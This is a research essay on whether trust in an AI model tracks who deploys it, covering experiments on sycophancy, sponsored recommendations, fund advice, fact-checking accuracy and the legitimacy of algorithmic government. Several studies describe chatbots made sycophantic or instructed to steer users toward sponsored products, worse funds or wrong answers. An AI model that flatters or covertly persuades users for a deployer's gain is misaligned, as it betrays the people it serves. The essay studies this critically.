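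Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, which raised the 29 points to 59, and found that it then brought people together less. They suggest that people expect a normal amount of flattery and allow for it, but don't notice when there is more. Less frequent AI users also converged less, which makes sense if they had not yet learned what to expect.

However, this slant favoured the user's opinion, and regular users have seen plenty of flattery. A slant towards the company's interests may be much harder to learn. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that people in long conversations with an assistant cannot reliably tell whether its answers serve them or the developer's interest in keeping them engaged. In the model, they should therefore discount the advice, because they don't know how much to subtract.

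### An adviser who expects suspicion

Subtraction also fails if the adviser can respond to it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this problem in 1982. In their model, an adviser knows the truth, a listener acts on the advice, and both know how far their interests differ.

Suppose the truth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the adviser wants the listener's estimate to be 10 too high. If the listener always subtracts 10, the adviser will add 20. The listener will then have to subtract 20, and so on, until precise figures are uninformative. The adviser can still give rough information, at best reporting whether the truth is above or below 30. The listener then guesses the middle of that range, 65 or 15. When the truth is exactly 30, the adviser would like a guess of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so the adviser gains nothing by lying. If the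 adviser wanted the estimate to be 25 or more too high, the listener could learn nothing.

Giving the advice less weight may not help. In the model by Liu and Sinchaisri, the adviser can aim for a particular final decision, and the listener averages the advice with their own view without inferring the adviser's goal. For example, an adviser who wants to move a listener from 100 to 130 can do so by recommending 145 if the listener gives advice a weight of 0.67, or 190 if the listener is suspicious and gives it only 0.33.

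Real advisers can't exaggerate without limit, because people would notice absurd figures. But a company that sees how thousands of customers respond to its chatbot could estimate how much they discount its advice and make the chatbot exaggerate enough to compensate.

### Paying people to mislead

Cain points out in the dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that Crawford and Sobel didn't examine a listener who is unaware of the adviser's incentives. The effect of disclosure depends on this case, because disclosure tells a listener about a conflict of interest they didn't know about.

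Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in an article also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, using 147 students and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read a suggestion and made their own estimate. They earned more for more accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was more accurate. Others earned more the further the estimator's figure was above the true value, and only some of their estimators read a note about this.

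| Average result | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Cain and colleagues argue that advisers exaggerated more to make up for the suspicion they expected, and felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Advisers raised their suggestions by $4, but the average gap between advice and estimate widened by less than $2.50, which could have been chance. Even this widening may not show suspicion, because someone who always moves the same share of the way towards advice will end up further from it when it is more extreme.

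The average estimate with disclosure was almost exactly right, even though individual estimates were further off. Participants tended to undervalue the jars, so the inflated advice pushed their average estimate towards the true value.

Cain describes a follow-up with 261 people that avoided this problem. Participants estimated the sale prices of real houses near their university, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers suggested about $204,000 on average when they earned more for accurate estimates. When they earned more for high estimates, they suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. This time, estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice significantly more.

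These results favour the motive explanation. The advisers were anonymous people from the same university, so estimators had little reason to think some were more able than others or belonged to a rival group, and nobody's data was at stake. But people don't always act on what they know about motives. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Warning them that someone was trying to push their answers up or down had no detectable effect.

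Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether disclosure helps. They argue that it works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most people with a conflict of interest are probably not lying on purpose, and a customer may find a bank's adviser sincere. Competition may also give advisers a reason to be accurate. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest, based on a later coin-jar experiment, that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

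With a chatbot, researchers can keep the adviser's instructions almost the same and change only what people know about its interests. This largely removes the reaction a human adviser would have to disclosure, so the results mainly reflect how listeners react, which is what matters for a deployer effect.

### Chatbots with something to sell

Commercial bias in chatbots is already a practical concern. According to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, Perplexity began testing ads in its AI products in 2024, and Microsoft's Copilot followed a few months later. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 language models, when gently encouraged in their instructions, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

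Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally, 26.8% did. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did.

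Another group talked to the same persuasive chatbot, but were warned that it would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label next to each of them. In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, 5.7 percentage points fewer than in the group without the warning and labels, a difference that could have been due to chance. These people knew which books the chatbot favored, so if they had fully corrected for its bias, the share choosing a sponsored book should have fallen back to about 20%.

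The chatbot's methods may explain why they didn't. It praised the sponsored books, but the tactics most closely linked to its success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. Even a reader who ignores the praise for a sponsored book can't easily work out what an honest adviser would have said in favour of the others.

Readers also lost little by following the advice. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were as good as the others on average, and a reader could sensibly ignore the label. People may be more careful when biased advice is likely to cost them money.

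The motive mattered slightly more once people learned the purpose of the experiment. The share who kept their book instead of taking $1 then fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen the labels. It barely changed in the search group.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of a deployer's name, in an experiment where bad advice cost people money. Participants chose how much to invest in each of six periods and then picked one of two invented funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%. The fund with the 9% fee is better for someone investing 45 units at a time, since (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8. The other fund is better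 for anyone investing 67 units or more. Every participant therefore had a correct choice of fund, regardless of how the index performed or how they felt about risk.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and the researchers instructed it to promote one fund, chosen at random. They told 600 investors only that it was an AI adviser. They told another 600 that it came from their bank, and that a participant playing the bank would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose. These investors didn't know which choice would trigger the bonus, so they couldn't tell which way the advice might be biased. A third group of 600 got advice from another participant, and knew that this participant also had a bonus.

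| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally described chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Greubel and colleagues had expected the bank's financial interest to make people sceptical, but its chatbot was about as influential as the neutral one. The difference between the two columns, which measures how far the chatbot could steer people, was 52.8 percentage points for the neutral chatbot and 54.8 for the bank's. Given the precision of these estimates, the bank's interest is unlikely to have reduced the chatbot's influence by more than about a fifth. The partisan warnings about ChatGPT cut its persuasiveness by roughly a quarter, so a bank's financial interest probably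 matters less to people than a claim that an AI favours the other party.

This counts against the motive explanation, but the bank description changed two things at once. Investors may have thought that a bank knows more about funds and also that it was less honest, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Adding a group who read about the bank but not the bonus would help to separate them. (The researchers also adjusted the chatbot's instructions to fit the bank description, so its wording may have differed slightly.)

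The "bank" was also another participant, with no history or reputation. An investor whose real bank once sold them a bad pension might react differently to its chatbot.

The human advisers steered people less than the chatbot did. An AI model that wasn't told who had given the advice rated the chatbot's arguments in the conversations as more persuasive, and this accounted for much of the difference. The result therefore doesn't show that people are more suspicious of humans with a bonus.

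Other studies suggest that commercial motives do put people off. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, reports that Farmer and Harding (2026) found explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce how much people will pay for a product recommended by an AI, compared with one recommended by a person. This fits the motive explanation, but the finding is about willingness to pay, and someone might follow a chatbot's choice of fund while refusing to pay extra for it.

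People may also underestimate how much a slant costs them. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) let people pay for the better of two recommendation algorithms. For each extra dollar they stood to gain from it, they were willing to pay only $0.15 more on average. In the model, such people act as if the slant were smaller than it is. A reputation for honest recommendations may therefore earn a deployer less than expected.

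A suspicious user can also ask for better advice instead of discounting what the AI says. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four requests that a user might add to get around a sponsored recommendation. The most effective one cut the rate of such recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. If a distrusted name prompted people to make such a request, they might then follow the improved advice closely, and their weight of advice would look like trust even though they had asked out of suspicion.

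### Competence, loyalty and data

The evidence for the other explanations is less direct. Competence can explain why the "American" and "Chinese" chatbots were about equally persuasive, because people trusted their competence equally even though they trusted the Chinese one's intentions less. But when an American law enforcement agency admitted that it lacked the expertise to use an AI tool fully, the admission had no detectable effect on people's trust or support. People may judge competence from a familiar name and pay little attention to direct evidence of it. Or they may consider competence when they take advice themselves but not when they are asked what an agency should be allowed to do.

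Loyalty is particularly hard to separate from beliefs about competence. Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, paid people to judge whether non-political news headlines were accurate, with advice from Democrats or Republicans. Democrats were less swayed by accurate advice from Republicans than from other Democrats. The advisers had no obvious reason to mislead anyone about such headlines, so suspicion of their motives is an unlikely cause. But Democrats may have sincerely believed that Republicans were worse judges, or disliked agreeing with them enough to give up some money.

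Showing people the advisers' past accuracy would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the record shows that both parties' advisers do equally well, a bias due to sincere beliefs should shrink, while one due to loyalty should persist. Researchers could run the same test with a single chatbot presented under the names of two parties. The effect of the warnings about ChatGPT's politics could be explained by either loyalty or suspicion of its motives, since readers learned both that it belonged to the other side and that its arguments might be slanted.

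Concerns about data often accompany concerns about motive, because advertisers want both information and influence. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) argues that AI companies have an incentive to profile users thoroughly so that advertising works better. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment with 179 people, a chatbot put personalised advertisements into its answers. Participants found these answers more credible than ordinary ones when the advertising was not disclosed. When it was, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, although about half still noticed no advertising. They objected to both manipulation and the use of their conversation history, so concerns about motive and data could both explain the loss of trust.

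The two concerns could affect reliance at different stages. Someone who suspects the deployer's motive can still ask a question and then discount the answer, while someone who worries about data may leave out part of the question, like the student in Shanghai who took her complaints about her university to a foreign chatbot. If the woman with the worn knee doesn't tell her insurer's chatbot that she can no longer climb stairs, its advice will be worse, even if the insurer is honest. An accuracy test in which every patient fully described their symptoms would then overstate how well the chatbot works for her.

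## Does trust that follows the deployer's name track how reliable the AI is?

On the limited evidence so far, trust that follows the deployer's name does not track the AI's reliability very well. Republicans and Democrats respond differently to Grok even though it is the same system for both, and people who never learn the right answers keep believing an AI that is consistently wrong. But few people can test a chatbot for themselves, so a deployer's reputation is sometimes the best evidence they have.

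### When is a deployer effect justified?

A deployer effect is calibrated only if the favoured deployer's system is more reliable for the task at hand, or if people can learn something new about reliability from the deployer's name. The woman with the worn knee is right to prefer her health service's chatbot to her insurer's if it gives better advice about knees, regardless of how well it books appointments.

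People can accept advice about as often as it is right and still rely on it poorly. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient needs surgery, and gets 80 right. One user accepts 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The user's acceptance rate matches the chatbot's accuracy, but the user is correct in only 68 cases, having accepted 64 right answers and rejected 4 wrong ones. Always following the chatbot would have made the user correct in 80 cases.

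| User | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80% of right and 80% of wrong advice | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Accepts 90% of right and 40% of wrong advice | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The user in the second row also accepts 80 answers in total, but does better than someone who accepts everything because they can partly tell good advice from bad. A study of appropriate reliance therefore needs to measure both the share of right advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject.

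A deployer's name can't improve both figures at once, because it is the same on every answer and so by itself can only make people accept more answers or fewer. Suppose the chatbot above appears under two names, and someone accepts 90% of its answers under one and 60% under the other, regardless of whether the answers are right. Their decisions will be correct in 74% of cases under the first name and 56% under the second. Each percentage-point drop in acceptance lowers the share of correct decisions by (2 × accuracy − 1) percentage points, which is 0.6 for this chatbot and zero for one that is right half the time.

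In an investment fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot promoted a fund chosen at random, so about half its advice was good. At that rate, the results imply that investors would pick the better fund about 61% of the time when the chatbot was described neutrally and 63% when it was described as a bank's, compared with 64% without advice. People used the advice badly under either description, and the bank's name hardly affected how well they used it.

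### How accurate are Grok and Perplexity?

When people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses split by party. Whether either party was right depends partly on how accurate Grok is.

The latest figures, reported by Wack and Warren, come from the September 2026 version of the paper by Renault and colleagues. Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok therefore did about as well as a human professional, but this is a rough measure of accuracy because the professionals disagreed so often.

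In the February version, Perplexity reached 57.7% agreement on a smaller set of 100 posts, compared with 54.5% for Grok and 64.0% for the fact-checkers. With so few posts, the 3-point gap between the two bots could easily be chance, so it isn't a good reason for Democrats to prefer Perplexity.

Accuracy can't explain the split over Grok either, because members of both parties were responding to the same system. Differences in what they already knew can't explain it, since the split appeared when people learned Grok's name. At least one party must have relied on Grok too much or too little, but these figures don't show which.

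Democrats could have reason to distrust Grok, even if it were accurate overall, if most of its mistakes favoured Republicans. But Renault and colleagues found that Grok was more likely to rate posts as inaccurate if they came from Republican-leaning accounts. Perplexity showed the same pattern, as did professional fact-checkers and ordinary users in earlier research. This result would be surprising if Grok had a strong Republican bias, though it may still have a slant on particular subjects.

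The choice of bot affects the answer people get. On posts that both bots rated, their verdicts matched 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one bot said "true" and the other "false". Someone who picks a bot for its politics has little reason to think its verdict is the better one when the two bots give opposite verdicts.

Wack and Warren's own check of Grok looks more favourable. They had one of Perplexity's models judge 600 cases, and it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But these percentages leave out posts that the model couldn't resolve or that Grok had rated as mixed, and two AI models may make the same mistakes.

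"Grok" is also the name of more than one system. In the February version of the paper, the Grok models that software developers can access directly agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. The human comparison in both versions of the paper concerns models from 2025. A newer Grok could be better or worse, and people's opinion of the name wouldn't necessarily change with it.

Users who want to check Grok's answers instead of relying on the deployer's name often have little to check. Only 30.4% of the answers that Wack and Warren studied named a source or included a link, while another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

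### Trusting an AI that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people learn from experience which AI to trust. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

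In the first two experiments, with 251 students in total, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which made persuasion harder because the AI had to persuade them to give a wrong answer. The table shows how often the AI succeeded on the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Feedback | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
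|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confidently right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confidently right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference to how much people relied on it (even the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). With feedback, people relied less on the AI that had been wrong, though it still persuaded 61% of those who were unsure of the answer.

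The AI was already persuasive in the first conversation, before it had earned people's trust, and mostly lost influence when they saw it make mistakes. A good record was also risky, because people who had just seen the AI get four questions right let it talk them out of a correct answer 67% of the time.

None of these experiments named an organisation behind the AI. But if a deployer's good reputation raises people's initial trust, they may keep that trust for a long time unless something reveals the system's errors. A bad reputation could likewise cause lasting distrust, because someone who dismisses an insurer's chatbot and never learns whether it was right has no reason to reconsider.

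People had some ability to recognise bad advice. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, which was about a question they had felt confident about, the AI changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. If it were right in 80 of 100 such disagreements, people who responded this way would end up correct in about 76 cases, 67 where they accepted its right answer and 9 where they rejected its wrong one. They would be correct in 80 if they followed it every time. Their own judgement would help only if the AI was right less than about 73% of the time. On the questions they were unsure about, which are presumably the ones people most want help with, the AI was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong.

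Noticing errors didn't always change what people did. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants said the always-right AI had made fewer mistakes than the always-wrong one, yet the two were equally persuasive at the end.

Even with feedback, people struggled to tell why an AI was wrong. In the first experiment, the researchers had instructed the always-wrong AI to mislead participants. Participants thought it about equally likely that the AI had made honest errors (5.7 on a seven-point scale) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). The cause matters for judging deployers because a user can sometimes correct for a known slant but can only give less weight to a careless adviser.

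Jones and colleagues point out that feedback is often missing outside the laboratory. People usually ask an AI about things they don't know. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and a failed job application could have many causes. If the woman tries physiotherapy and her knee improves, she still won't know whether surgery would have worked better.

### Telling people how accurate an AI is

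If people can't discover an AI's accuracy through use, someone could tell them. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with AI lie detectors. They gave 545 Americans transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and paid them for picking the real one. Participants made their own guesses for five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Only half of the participants learned its accuracy before choosing whether to switch.

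| AI's accuracy | Switched to AI's guess, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | about 0 |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

When people weren't told how accurate the AIs were, they relied on all three to about the same extent. On average, they expected whichever AI they had to be right 60% of the time. When they were told the accuracy, they relied less on the two weaker AIs, as they should have.

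The benefit of disclosure is less certain than it appears in the table. People with the least accurate AI ended up right about 26% of the time if its accuracy was hidden and 25% if it was disclosed. Disclosure looks helpful only because, before seeing the AI, the first group was right roughly 31% of the time and the second roughly 25%. People were assigned to the groups at random, so this difference was probably luck. The fall in switching is better evidence that people used the information.

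Disclosure also didn't make people rely enough on the best AI. Anyone who always took its guess would have been right 60% of the time, but participants were right only 46% to 48% of the time. They were about 60% confident in their own guesses, which were right about 37% of the time, so learning that the AI was 60% accurate gave them little reason to defer to it. People need to know their own accuracy as well as the AI's to rely on it sensibly.

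This experiment didn't name a deployer either, but people who expected the AI to be more accurate were more likely to switch to its guess. This suggests that a respected name could increase reliance by raising the expected accuracy from 60% to 70% without changing the actual accuracy. Researchers could add names to this design and disclose the AI's accuracy to only some participants, to see whether a deployer's reputation still affects people who know the measured accuracy.

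People also have to believe the stated accuracy. In a Dutch experiment on evaluating teachers, participants read that a score was 95% accurate, but only about 12% followed the score when other evidence contradicted it.

### Advice that fits what people already believe

That result comes from *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022), which reports three studies of whether people defer too readily to algorithms. Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a written evaluation by a member of the personnel staff and a score predicting the teacher's performance. The score came from either an algorithm or human consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation.

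In the first study, 605 Dutch citizens chose which teacher to dismiss. They deferred to the algorithm no more than to the consultants, with 11.5% following the algorithm's score and 11.9% the consultants'. Most instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

For some of the 904 citizens in the second study, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, instead of a typical Dutch one. These participants were more inclined to follow the score and dismiss her. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more when it matches a stereotype. The effect was about as strong for the consultants' score as for the algorithm's.

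This trust is miscalibrated, because the teacher's surname gave no reason to think the score was more accurate. Measuring only how often people followed the score would not have revealed the problem.

The third study, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to help predict risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials also differ from other citizens in training and experience, and nobody ran the same study with them before the scandal. People may hide prejudice more carefully in a survey when discrimination is in the news.

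All three studies attributed the score to the same invented organisation, so they don't show whether a deployer's name has a similar effect. It might if, for example, people who distrust the police ignore a police AI's warnings about their own neighbourhood but accept its warnings about another. Their average reliance could look reasonable even though prejudice determined whom they suspected.

### When a reputation is good evidence

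People who rely on a deployer's name may be using the best information they have. In an experiment that changes only the name, only the researchers know that the advice is the same under both names. Outside the laboratory, a hospital has staff who can check its chatbot's medical advice, and it has more to lose than a campaign if the advice harms someone.

Suppose health services' chatbots answer questions about knees correctly 85% of the time and insurers' chatbots 70%. Someone who knows only this is right to think the health service's advice is more likely to be correct, even if the two chatbots they use are identical. So if people in an experiment trust a chatbot more or less depending on who deploys it, that alone doesn't show they are being unreasonable.

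The deployer's name could still affect trust more than the difference in reliability justifies. If this person would be right only 60% of the time alone and can't tell when either chatbot is wrong, they should follow whichever one they have. Rejecting the insurer's advice would lower their chance of being right from 70% to 60%. When the advice is a number, people can move part of the way toward it, so they should give somewhat less weight to a source that is somewhat less reliable.

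A deployer's reputation is weak evidence that its AI is reliable if the deployer earned that reputation for something else. A hospital with excellent surgeons may have bought its chatbot from the same supplier as an insurer, and it could replace the model next month while keeping the hospital's name on the chatbot.

Reputations also depend on people finding out about mistakes. A navigation app that sends drivers into dead ends will soon get a bad reputation because they notice. But if users can't tell when advice about pensions or medical treatment is wrong, as the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest, a chatbot's good reviews may reflect its manner more than its accuracy. Independent tests of the version people use would be much better evidence of how reliable it is.

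A deserved reputation can also mislead people in the rare cases where the deployer has something to gain. An insurer's customers might have good reason to trust its chatbot on most questions, but not when they need an expensive operation that the insurer would have to pay for.

### Refusing advice that is probably right

Calibration concerns only whether people judge an AI's reliability correctly. Someone can judge it correctly and still have good reason not to use it.

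Privacy is one such reason. Suppose the insurer's chatbot would raise the woman's chance of choosing the right treatment by 10 percentage points, and she values the right choice at £1,000. The advice is then worth £100 to her on average. If she expects describing her symptoms to raise her premiums by more than £100, she is better off not asking, even if the chatbot is accurate.

But while privacy is a reason not to ask the insurer's AI, it doesn't give her a reason to disbelieve the answer. Once she has described her knee and read the advice, the insurer has the information, and ignoring good advice won't get it back. If she still gives the insurer's advice less weight than the health service's, she must doubt its quality or object to it on some other ground.

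Protest works similarly. A person who left ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon deal might admit that it gives better answers than the chatbot they use now, and accept the worse answers on principle. If the deal also convinced them that ChatGPT had become worse at explaining tax forms, they would probably be mistaken, since a military contract is weak evidence of that.

Researchers could separate these cases by asking people to estimate the accuracy of each deployer's AI, rewarding good estimates, and then asking which AI they would use. If a deployer's name changed people's choices but not their estimates, they would be objecting to the organisation rather than its advice.

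Refusing to use an AI on principle is easier to defend when the person refusing bears the consequences. If a doctor ignores an accurate diagnostic tool because they dislike the company that sells it, a patient may suffer. A visa applicant, by contrast, can't refuse the visa office's system, however strongly they object.

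## Does public acceptance give a deployer the right to decide by AI?

Public acceptance doesn't by itself give a deployer the right to make decisions by AI. People may accept a system because they don't know how it works, or reject one because they dislike the party in power. Some philosophers think good decisions are enough to create the right, while others think the community must have authorised whoever makes them.

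The question matters most for decisions that people can't opt out of, such as a visa office's.

### Being accepted and being entitled

A deployer has legitimacy in the descriptive sense if people believe it has a right to its power, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that research on automated decisions often confuses the two. Someone who says that the police have no right to use facial recognition is making a normative claim, so a poll showing public approval wouldn't refute it. The public can also misjudge an organization, as it did with Volkswagen and Enron, which had good reputations until their misconduct came to light.

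Stone and Mittelstadt think such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because people stop questioning systems they deal with every day, computers seem objective, and companies often keep the details secret. Public opinion still matters in practice, because a deployer that loses support may have to change or withdraw its system.

Political scientists often divide legitimacy by where it comes from. Fritz Scharpf distinguished participation, where people have a say, from results, where a government solves their problems. Vivien Schmidt added the quality of the procedure in between, such as whether it is open and fair. In the British visa experiment, greater accuracy raised support and the lack of an appeal lowered it, so people cared about both results and procedure. We can't tell from either finding how much they would care about having a say in whether the visa office used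 AI at all.

### When following an authority helps you

*The Problem of Authority* revises and defends the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's influential "service conception", which bases authority on how well it serves the people under it. On this view, a body normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following its instructions than by deciding for yourself. Its instructions then replace your own judgement instead of being one more thing to weigh up. Getting the answer right must also matter more than deciding for yourself, which is probably not the case when you are choosing whom to marry.

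Suppose a shopkeeper already has a duty to pay her fair share of tax but would work out the right amount only 60% of the time. If the tax office's AI is right 90% of the time, she has good reason to pay the amount it calculates. An accountant who would be right 95% of the time has less reason to defer to the AI, so the same office can have more authority over one person than another.

In Raz's theory, the deployer's identity can matter when an instruction is useful only if other people follow it too and only some organisations can get people to act together. A ministry can get everyone to drive on the left, but a navigation app with a few thousand users can't. For tax bills, the deployer's name seems irrelevant, since a company's AI that produced identical bills would be just as accurate.

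*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test doesn't capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Suppose, for example, that a consultancy's AI could write a better national budget than parliament. Parliament would then have good reason to take the consultancy's advice, but most people wouldn't think the consultancy was entitled to impose the budget.

### The same decisions from different deployers

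Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that those who govern others must pursue the right ends, follow proper procedures and have a right to their power. Lazar's example is the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Lazar finds the board's decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but concludes that it lacks the authority to govern because Facebook created it and the people subject to its rulings never authorised it.

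A ministry and a company could run identical copies of a system that decides who gets welfare benefits, and refuse the same people. By Lazar's argument, claimants would still have reasons to care which one is in charge. A company that can change the system whenever it likes exposes claimants to the risk of bad decisions, even if it never makes one. It also puts itself above them if it settles disputed moral questions without giving them a say.

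Suppose each copy wrongly refuses 5 claimants in every 100. Lazar thinks a democratically authorised body that follows proper procedures can justify those mistakes to the five people better than a company that took on the job itself. His reason is that the community gave the body the job knowing it would sometimes be wrong.

The argument works less well for visas. Applicants can't vote in the country they hope to enter, so they haven't authorised its ministry any more than they have authorised a company.

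A public deployer may also hand some of its power to a developer. American courts have used COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, to inform decisions about pre-trial detention. Lazar (2022) points out in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that the head of Northpointe, the firm behind COMPAS, could affect such decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Voters never authorised Northpointe to do this, though they may have authorised the courts. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that power needs a new justification when automation gives it to someone new or changes what its holder can do. A bank that already sets loan terms under existing law may not need a new justification.

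In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must let people understand public decisions and take part in them, and that reliance on complex algorithms makes both harder. On this view, people must be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just know that it picks them out.

This objection applies equally to a ministry and a company if neither can explain its system, but the deployer matters if one is more open. Companies may want to protect trade secrets, though tax authorities also have a reason for secrecy, since evaders could exploit knowledge of how their systems work.

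*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to other wrongs, such as breaches of what a government owes the public. It argues that algorithms don't seem to have such obligations. But the organisations that deploy them do. A ministry, for example, can owe a claimant an explanation. This reply therefore arguably makes the deployer's identity more important.

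### The case for judging only the decisions

A wrong bail decision does a defendant the same harm whoever made it. Suppose a public body's system would get 8% of 10,000 bail decisions wrong, and a company's would get 5% of them wrong. Choosing the public system because of who runs it would mean 300 more wrong decisions, and it would be hard to justify those to the defendants by saying that the proper authority made them.

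Someone who cares only about the quality of decisions can also account for many of Lazar's worries. If a company might weaken its system next year to save money, that is a reason to expect worse decisions. On this view, public bodies are preferable only to the extent that laws and elections keep their decisions good. Democratic authorisation is also often weak, because few voters know what software their government uses, and many voted for a party that lost.

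Danaher, who thinks both results and procedures matter, also warns against simply rejecting algorithms. They can find tax evaders whom understaffed agencies would miss, and with care they might be less biased than officials.

The case is strongest where people agree on what a good decision is, as they more or less do for parking permits but not for bail. A system that detains more defendants will prevent some crimes, but it will also jail more people who would have committed none. An accuracy figure can't settle how many unnecessary detentions are justified to prevent one crime. Somebody has to decide that, and it matters whether they have the right to. The deployer's identity therefore probably matters much more for bail than for parking permits, even if both systems work equally well.

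### More trust, less control

A government that uses AI efficiently can gain trust even as its citizens feel they are losing control. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* tested this with 1,201 people in the UK. Each read three descriptions, one about tax, one about welfare benefits and one about assessing the risk of releasing people on bail.

Some descriptions had human officials doing the work, and others had AI doing routine tasks with clear benefits. The rest mentioned the same benefits but added one of three risks: the government would become dependent on AI, people would find AI decisions hard to challenge, or nobody would be able to see how the AI reached them. Participants then rated statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government".

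| Description | Feeling of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but the government depends on it | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but its reasoning is hidden | 5.43 |

Trust in government rose from 3.21 with human officials to 3.71 when people read about AI's benefits. When they also read about a risk, trust fell below its level with human officials. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

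In Scharpf's terms, the promise of better results raised trust, but people felt they had less of a say. A government that tracked only trust would have missed the second effect.

However, the warnings were only about AI. Human officials can be hard to challenge or slow to explain themselves, and reading about that might have lowered trust too. The government also deployed the system in every version, so the experiment can't show whether people would feel less in control if a company ran it.

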